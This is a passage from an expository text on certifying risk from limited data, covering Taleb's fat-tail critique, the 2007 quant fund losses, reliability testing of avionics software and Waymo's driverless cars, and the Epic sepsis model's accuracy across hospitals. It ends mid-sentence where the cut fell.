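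A ten-sigma loss counts heavily against the Gaussian even if we object to Taleb's choice of rival. His t distribution has no finite standard deviation, so "ten sigma" has no literal meaning under it. But a t distribution with a tail exponent of 4 has a finite standard deviation, and it gives a ten-sigma loss a probability of about one in 14,000, which is nearly 10¹⁹ times the probability under the Gaussian.

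The partners also can't explain the loss by saying that, among many funds, one was bound to be unlucky. If 10,000 funds each traded for a hundred years, the chance of even one such daily loss would still be about 2 in 10¹⁵.

The calculation shows that the Gaussian model was wrong as the fund used it, but not which part was wrong. The fund may have had the right shape but the wrong standard deviation. If the true figure was two and a half times the estimate, a "ten sigma" loss was a four-sigma one, with a probability of about one in 32,000. The failed prediction counts against a whole set of assumptions, as it did with the orbit of Uranus.

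Quiet days are much weaker evidence in the other direction. If the program behind the veil is either the plain Gaussian or its rival with one rare draw in 1,000, each ordinary day multiplies the odds on the plain Gaussian by only 1/0.999, and 1,000 ordinary days multiply them by about 2.7. Someone who initially thought the two programs equally probable should then give the plain Gaussian a probability of only 73 per cent. The turkey's evidence was similarly weak, and it had never considered an alternative like the second program.

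### "25 sigma" in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large sums. The economists Khandani and Lo cite press reports that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost between 5 and 30 per cent that month. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

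Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, took the remark literally. They quote a commentator who joked that such things should happen only once in 100,000 years. Under a Gaussian, a daily loss that rare is only about 5.4 standard deviations. A 25-standard-deviation loss has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, so with 250 trading days a year the expected wait for one is about 10¹³⁵ years. Dowd and colleagues remark drily that there must be many very unlucky financial institutions, and they list other large losses, including those at Bear Stearns, UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup in 2007.

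Taleb (2010) makes a similar point in *The Hard Problem* about people who say that an event should happen once in 10,000 years. He observes that nobody has watched a market for that long, so the figure must come from a theory. The rarer an event is, the less data people have about it and the more they depend on theory to calculate its probability.

The moves came on several days in a row, which is further evidence against the model. If the days were independent, two such moves in a row would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁷⁵. Market losses often come in runs. *Critical Market Crashes* examines unbroken runs of falling or rising prices for 29 companies, including the 20 largest in the United States. The most extreme runs were about ten times as common as the fitted curve implied. A bank that estimates its daily risk correctly may therefore still underestimate what it can lose in a week.

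### The fourth quadrant

Taleb uses two distinctions to mark where statistical forecasts are dangerous. One is whether a quantity is thin-tailed or fat-tailed. The other is whether a decision depends only on whether something happens or also on how large it is. Together they give four quadrants, which we can illustrate as follows:

| | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether it happens matters | A bet on a coin toss | A bet on whether a war will break out this year |
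| Its size matters too | The total weight of a ferry's passengers | A bank's losses, or deaths in a pandemic |

Taleb thinks that ordinary statistics works very well in both thin-tailed cases. In the fourth quadrant, at the bottom right, he advises against basing decisions on estimated probabilities. Even someone who has chosen the right kind of model can be badly wrong. If the true standard deviation of a Gaussian is 25 per cent larger than the estimate, a "12 sigma" loss is more than 200 billion times as probable as calculated.

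His alternative is to change our exposure, which is how much a given event would harm us. He illustrates this with a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of the day's market move. If the moves over seven days are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the holder gains 2. If they are 0 on six days and 5 on the seventh, he loses 18. The average move is 5/7 in both weeks, so a holder who predicted the average correctly would still have lost 18 in the second week. If the contract also limited the loss on any one day to 5, the second week would bring a gain of 1, and the holder would not need to know how probable a move of 5 was.

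Taleb calls this "clipping tails". It moves a decision from the fourth quadrant into the third, the thin-tailed case in which size matters. He advises insurers always to set an upper limit in a contract if a catastrophe is possible. He also recommends keeping spare capacity, such as cash that looks idle in good years. On one day in August 2007, he reports, Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average number of transactions, and he asks whether 29 times would have broken the system.

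A cap provides a different kind of certificate from a forecast, because the holder can deduce his greatest possible loss from the terms of the contract, whatever the distribution of market moves. But this holds only if the other party pays. The American insurer AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities, and in 2008 it needed a government rescue to meet its obligations. Protection also costs money, and anyone deciding how much to spend on it needs at least a rough idea of how likely the loss is. Taleb's advice therefore works best when a cap is cheap and ruin is possible, and is less helpful when, for example, a town must choose between a higher flood wall and a new hospital.

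### What statisticians replied

Taleb's book *The Black Swan* appeared in 2007, and the journal *The American Statistician* published several responses that August. Robert Lund thought professional statisticians would find the book naive. Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe praised parts of it but considered many of its attacks on statistics unfounded. Aaron Brown complained that Taleb wrote as though he had never heard of robust estimation or of methods that assume no particular distribution, but still urged statisticians to read the book.

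They were right that statisticians had studied outliers for decades and had never believed that everything is Gaussian. Taleb has since said that his quarrel is with people who use statistical tools without understanding them, not with those who design the tools. But robust methods do not meet his main objection. The median is robust because one enormous value hardly changes it, which helps if that value is a typing error but is a serious fault if it is the loss that makes a bank fail.

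Extreme-value theory is a better reply, because it deals directly with the largest values. An engineer who plans a flood wall around the worst flood on record assumes that no worse flood can happen, even though that flood itself must have broken an earlier record. For nearly all the distributions statisticians use, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a curve from one family, the generalised Pareto distributions. The engineer can therefore fit one of these curves to the highest floods on record and extend it to floods that nobody has seen. Dutch engineers used methods of this kind to set the height of sea defences after the flood of 1953, designing for a water level expected less than once in 10,000 years.

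Taleb uses the theory himself. He and Pasquale Cirillo estimated the average number of deaths in large wars by fitting the tail and calculating the average from the fitted curve. The result was more than three times the average of the recorded wars. If the distribution is Pareto, this approach is far more efficient than averaging the observations. With 1,000 observations under the 80/20 rule, the standard error of the estimated exponent is about 0.04, which gives an estimated average of roughly 6 to 9 times the minimum, compared with a true value of 7.2.

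But people have to estimate the exponent from the few largest values, and small errors in it greatly change the estimated chance of extreme values. The chance that a Pareto quantity exceeds 100 times its minimum is one in 10,000 if α is 2, and one in a million if α is 3. When Taleb compared more than 40,000 estimates from economic data, he found a typical error of more than 1. He says in the 2020 book that people can estimate the exponent accurately. This is therefore true for ideal samples from a fixed Pareto distribution, but perhaps not for the markets he traded in.

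One can also try to avoid choosing a distribution. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) analyses 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones share index, including a fall of 13.84 per cent in the crash of 2020. Under a Gaussian fitted to all the returns, the probability of a fall of more than 10 per cent on a given day is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper instead uses the size of the largest fall and the number of observations to set an upper limit on the probability of a larger one. For a fall of more than 20 per cent, the limit is about one in 2,900 days, or once in 11.6 years.

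This is a much more sensible figure, but no limit calculated from a sample alone can be correct for every source. If falls of 21 per cent occurred independently and on average once in 1,000 days, about 13 per cent of records of this length would contain none. An investor with one of those records could easily set the limit too low. Extreme-value theory and this method can both provide conditional certificates, but these fail if the source changes.

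### Pandemic forecasts and knowledge of mechanisms

In 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They blamed the failure on poor data, wrong assumptions and models too sensitive to small changes in their inputs. Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in the same journal that forecasters should never have tried to predict a single number of deaths. Cirillo and Taleb had studied 72 past epidemics and found death tolls so fat-tailed that the fitted curve had no finite average, although the size of the world's population makes the real average finite. In their view, the failure of the forecasts was no reason to relax, because people take precautions against the worst outcomes, not the average one.

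Taleb adds that the risk to one person is a poor guide to the risk to everyone. Early in 2020 some commentators compared the danger of dying of Covid-19 with that of drowning in a swimming pool. The comparison may have been accurate for a single person at that time, but an infection makes the neighbours more likely to fall ill, while a drowning does not put them at greater risk. A disease is therefore a more plausible cause of two billion deaths than swimming pools are.

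Ioannidis and his colleagues accepted that strong precautions are legitimate while little is known about a new disease, but they objected to relying on the history of extreme outbreaks once better evidence exists. In the second century, when nobody could identify a pathogen, the record of past plagues might have been the best guide. Today scientists can identify the virus, measure how many people have had it and work out who is most likely to die of it. Forecasts that this evidence makes implausible should then be dropped, because acting on them can also do great harm.

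Both sides have a good point, but the points apply at different times. In January 2020 nobody knew how deadly the virus was, and closing borders too early would have done far less harm than closing them too late. By the summer, antibody surveys had narrowed the range of plausible death rates, and a curve fitted to epidemics since antiquity was of little further use for predicting this one, though it was still relevant to the next unknown virus.

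The same objection applies to Taleb's work more generally. The regress begins with an observer who has only past results, but people can often investigate what produces those results. Engineers know that the total weight of a ferry's passengers cannot become extreme, because human biology limits how heavy each passenger can be. A visitor to the farm could learn more about the turkey's prospects from the farmer's order book than from watching another thousand meals. Taleb's own emphasis on the butcher supports this, since the butcher and the turkey can count the same number of meals, but only the butcher knows their purpose.

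Explanations can also give false comfort. In 2004 Ben Bernanke, who later headed the US central bank, gave several reasons for a long period of increasing economic stability. Taleb compares him to the turkey. The reasons were plausible, but they left out the debts building up in the banking system.

Khandani and Lo proposed that the losses of August 2007 began when one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, which pushed prices against other funds with similar holdings and forced them to sell as well. If they are right, anyone who knew the mechanism would have expected losses on several days in a row, and the Gaussian figure of 10¹³⁵ years did not reflect the real risk. But funds keep their holdings secret, so even afterwards Khandani and Lo had to rely on indirect evidence. A regulator with the power to inspect those holdings could have estimated the danger in July if it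 had thought to compare them.

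## Aircraft software and driverless cars: what a record without failures proves

Taleb's turkey had a record of 1,000 meals and no other evidence. An engineer who wants to install a new flight-control computer in airliners may be in a similar position, with many hours of testing and no failures. The most a failure can destroy is one aircraft and the people aboard, so she has less reason than a bank to worry about fat-tailed losses. She mainly needs to know how often the computer will fail.

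### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that a perfect record leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

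If a system's true failure probability p were above 3/n, fewer than 5 per cent of series of n independent tests would end without a failure. An engineer who sees no failures in n such tests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n. For a spam filter that sorts 1,000 i.i.d. test messages without a mistake, this puts the error rate below 0.3 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of only 3.9 per cent at the same confidence level, because it must also hold for filters that make many mistakes, whose test scores vary more.

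The rule also works for hours or miles if failures occur independently at a constant rate. A perfect record rules out a suspected failure rate only when the record is long enough that this rate would produce three failures on average. The 3 becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

### A billion hours

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this figure as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

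By the rule of three, an engineer needs 3 billion failure-free hours to support the target, which would take about 342,000 years of testing with one unit or 342 years with a thousand. The 10 per cent chance implies that the whole fleet flies only about 100 million hours in its lifetime. Even if every aircraft retired without a failure, the record would support a limit of only 3 failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target.

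Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could be tested in 1.3 years, but a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second.

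Engineers also correct the faults they find, and reliability growth models use the history of corrections to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. For one program, the model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would take 340,000 years. Even for the most favourable program, it predicted 45,000 years. Faults that cause frequent errors show up early, so the ones that remain cause errors only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

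Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how long the software will probably run before its first failure. Suppose it fails at an unknown constant rate, and the observer gives every possible rate equal weight beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives 1/2. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Laplace's calculation gave much the same result for a run of successes. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before the program had an even chance of running for another billion.

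Someone with stronger prior beliefs needs less testing, but their confidence then comes mostly from those beliefs. Suppose an engineer can test a system for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that it will then run for a million hours without failure. With a standard prior from the family Littlewood and Strigini use, she must believe before the test that the system has an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failure.

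The airliner requirement that Littlewood and Strigini cite excludes software faults from its one-in-a-billion figure. The industry's guidance on avionics software also sets no numerical target, because its drafters found no method that could establish one with enough confidence. It asks for good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the figure comes from an analysis of the danger to passengers, it should cover every cause of failure. Their logic is right, but a regulator who insisted on proof could not approve any complex software for this use.

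### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

Cars crash often enough that a driving record can prove more. In 2013, Americans suffered 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take far longer, because the typical random error in a count of x deaths is about √x. Testers would need to observe 96 deaths,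 which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row of the table assumes that the cars really are 20 per cent safer than human drivers and that testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this.

| What testers want to show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
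| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Google had 55 test cars at the time, which had covered 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars to the public, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods. The largest figures depend on how small an improvement testers want to detect. The 11 billion miles rise to 215 billion if the cars are only 5 per cent safer, while about 580 million would probably be enough if they are 80 per cent safer.

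### What Waymo's miles have settled

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in American cities. According to Waymo's public safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the total grows by about 50 million miles a quarter.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
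|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. The reduction varies by type of crash. The cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93, and 88 rear-end collisions with injuries, where it predicts 169. Three crashes caused a serious injury or death, compared with a predicted 58. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true average is 7.8 such crashes, so the reduction is still about 87 per cent or more if the benchmark is right.

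The human benchmark is more doubtful than Waymo's own crash rate. Waymo must report to the federal government any contact that causes damage or injury, whereas the human figures come from police reports. For the human figures, Waymo's analysts include only ordinary passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault. They also assume that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported, and raise the human injury rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

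*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of the comparisons that Waymo researchers have published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. The second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the second study found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries.

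In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published a more independent check. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for the driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. To make the two sets of crashes comparable, the researchers judged whether a "reasonable person" would have called the police, and excluded 78 per cent of the driverless cars' reported incidents as too minor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The result depends partly on those judgements. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the same study found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

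The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the IIHS study found a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent). Waymo's own injury rates in the two cities are similar, but its human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix. It is well established that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

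Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that new cars with expensive sensors are bound to do better than a human-driven fleet full of old cars, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic braking works. But an insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) compared Waymo's record over 25.3 million miles with that of the latest generation of human-driven cars and still found 90 per cent fewer injury claims, which answers much of the objection.

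Another difficulty is that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) finds in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. A crash involving an empty car can injure fewer people, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Empty cars cannot explain the reduction in injured pedestrians, however, and they have little effect on whether an airbag opens in the other car.

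### Deaths, and cities with few miles

Waymo's record does not yet show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect almost three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Their first test requires 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo would have fallen just short even with no deaths, and its record includes one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but a human driver's record would include the same crash.

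Even if this were the only death, cars exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a record at least this good about one time in five. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to meet the test. At 50 million miles a quarter, it could reach that total in less than a year, if there were no more deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take more than 40 years at that pace. The national rate is also a rough standard for taxis that have driven mainly on city streets.

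Small samples cause the same problem for more common outcomes. In June 2026 Waymo cited Atlanta as a clear example of its safety. Its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there without a crash that caused serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, there would still have been about a 30 per cent chance of no such crashes. Its reductions in lesser injuries and airbag crashes in Atlanta are statistically significant, so they are much better evidence.

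### New software and new streets

The rule of three assumes that nothing relevant changes during the recorded period or after it. Developers keep changing their software, usually to improve it. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad correction can do. The only direct way to rule this out is to run the corrected version for a long time.

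Suppose a company installed new software every month and counted only the miles driven by the current version. At Waymo's pace, each version would cover about 17 million miles. If a version had no serious crashes, the rule would put its serious-crash rate below 0.18 per million miles, only slightly below the human benchmark of 0.21. If it also had no deaths, the limit on its death rate would be about 16 times the rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

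Most changes affect only part of the software, so discarding all the earlier miles would be wasteful. To use them, an assessor has to state how sure she is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If she is 90 per cent sure of that, and 95 per cent sure that the old version's failure rate was below some limit, she can be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version's rate is below the same limit. More miles with the old version can raise this minimum to 90 per cent but no further.

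New places can change the failure rate even if the software stays the same. If a car has serious crashes only on ice, and ice covers the road for 0.1 per cent of its miles in the old cities but 5 per cent in a new one, its crash rate will be 50 times as high in the new city. El Español reports that Waymo plans to operate in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Waymo's comparison covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, where ice and snow are rare, so those miles provide little evidence about a Canadian winter. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incident in Phoenix. Waymo evidently learned of this danger from something other than its crash statistics.

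### Proof, process and backup systems

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that part of a program has a certain property, such as never sending two contradictory commands at once. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible case. But Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor led their software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software largely did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met the specification would not have prevented the crashes.

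An assessor can allow for such errors by counting every case with a false assumption as a failure. If she thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that one of a proof's assumptions is false, the proof cannot support a claim that the probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000, however rigorous it is.

Evidence about the development process has a similar limit. Suppose a company has used the same method for ten earlier systems, all of which met their targets. An assessor with no other information can apply Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next system an 11/12 chance of meeting its target. That still leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. This estimate also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

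Designers also try to improve reliability by having separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each version failed on one input in 2,000, independently of the other, both would fail together on one in 4 million. But some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails at random on half of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version still fails on one input in 2,000, but both now fail together on one in 4,000, which is 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. In experiments, a second version has helped, but much less than independent failures would imply.

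### Conservative Bayesian inference

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a way to combine such evidence with a test record. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to driverless cars. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates, but an assessor can seldom justify that much detail. In the conservative version, she states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them makes the car look worst.

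Suppose design reviews and simulations have made someone 90 per cent sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. If she represented this belief with an exponential curve because it is mathematically convenient, she would be committed to a much stronger claim than the one she made: that she was 99.99999999 per cent sure, before any driving, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

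To avoid this, let h be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and suppose the car has driven t miles without a death. The worst prior puts 90 per cent of the probability on a rate of exactly h/10, because lower rates would explain the clean record better. It puts the other 10 per cent just above h, because higher rates would explain the record worse. The chance of a clean record is e^(−0.1ht) in the first case and about e^(−ht) in the second, so by Bayes's theorem

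odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver = 9 × e^(0.9ht)

For a probability of 95 per cent the odds must be 19 to 1, which requires 76 million miles without a death.

| Prior confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Miles without a death needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

With a prior confidence of 50 per cent, the assessor needs more than the 275 million miles given by the rule of three, although the 95 per cent figure does not mean quite the same thing in the two calculations. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) likewise find that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

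The method protects the assessor from claiming more than she meant to, but it does not show whether the 90 per cent was justified. If only half of the designs she rates this highly meet the target, she should use the row for 50 per cent and needs about four times as many miles. This is a serious worry because expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, as Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*.

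Testing without failures adds almost nothing to confidence in aircraft software. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program contains no dangerous faults. After 10,000 hours without a failure, her confidence that it meets the one-in-a-billion target rises from 90 to 90.00009 per cent under the same worst-case calculation. She would need about 750 million failure-free hours to reach 95 per cent.

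### Asking less of the software

Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that practical testing cannot show that software fails as rarely as avionics requires. One response is to design the whole system so that it can tolerate less reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. To support that figure, an emergency shutdown program must handle about 30,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure, which is a feasible test.

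If the plant needs more protection, its designers can add a second shutdown system that works on a different principle, for instance one without software. If each system failed once in 10,000 demands and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 100 million demands. But an earthquake, or a mistake about what counts as an emergency, could make both fail, so the designers still have to look for common causes of failure.

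## A sepsis warning model: what guarantees remain when conditions change

A driverless car may crash more often in a city with icy roads, and a medical program may make more mistakes in a hospital with different patients. Both are examples of distribution shift, which means that the data a system learned from and the cases it handles in use come from different sources.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment makes survival more likely. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospital staff of sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a score for each patient from the hospital's records and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three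 health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published the best-known independent test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7 per cent.

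The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model achieved only 0.63 at Michigan. With an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent), although it produced alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with alerts had sepsis.

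Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public health authorities use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had analysed its data incorrectly. Epic may therefore have honestly tested how well the model predicts sepsis that doctors are about to recognise anyway, which is less useful than predicting the cases they would miss.

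Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7 per cent of the variation in the results to real differences between sites rather than chance.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version trained on a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Hospitals can tune it to their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version.

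*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the model silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, with its scores hidden from clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also tested it silently, at Tufts Medicine near Boston, but without tuning it to local records.

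| Study of the second version | Tuned locally | AUC per hospital stay | AUC per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |

One AUC column covers whole stays, and the other covers individual scores. For whole stays at Tufts, the researchers used a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and any other patient's highest score during the entire stay. This favours the model because it ignores sepsis patients' earlier false alarms, and because half the patients without sepsis left within about five hours and had little time to set one off. Judging each score separately is closer to what a nurse experiences, and on that basis Tufts would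 have had 24 false alerts for every true one. The lack of local tuning may partly explain the low figure of 0.62, since the tuned versions did much better on similar measures.

### Patients, records and treatment

The model's performance varies with the patients a hospital treats. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The second version also did worse at the two large referral hospitals in the 2026 study than at the other two systems. Sepsis tended to begin later in the stay at those two hospitals, and such cases are harder to predict than infections patients already have when they arrive.

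Hospitals also differ in what they record and when. The second version is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic advises ignoring those scores. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases began in that hour with no blood count available, compared with 10 per cent at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. To catch 60 per cent of the remaining cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected.

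Even the definition of sepsis affects a model's measured accuracy. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions the researchers used. A model can thus appear to gain or lose accuracy when only the definition has changed.

The third cause is treatment. Suppose a model correctly warns that each of 100 patients has a 40 per cent chance of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat them all, and only 10 develop it. The warnings prevented 30 cases, but comparing the 40 expected cases with the 10 actual ones would suggest that the model overestimates the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls such a model a victim of its own success. Hospitals could avoid the distortion by withholding the warnings for a random group of patients, but *Post-Market Surveillance of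 Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this may put those patients at risk.

Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Sepsis-3 counts patients as infected only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt doctors to do both. In the 2026 study, sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals adopted the new version, which is some evidence against a large effect. But the hospitals had already used alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates may have included the same distortion.

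### Why no method can handle every shift

Suppose a model is trained on data from hospitals with no chemotherapy patients, and a cancer hospital wants to use it. Two possibilities fit the training data equally well. In one, a certain pattern of blood results means sepsis in chemotherapy patients, and its absence means no sepsis. In the other, the reverse is true. Any answer a rule gives for these patients is right under one possibility and wrong under the other, so under one of them the rule must be wrong at least half the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses an argument of this kind to show that no method using only the original data can guarantee low error under both possibilities.

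A guarantee must therefore limit how the new hospital can differ. The standard one is
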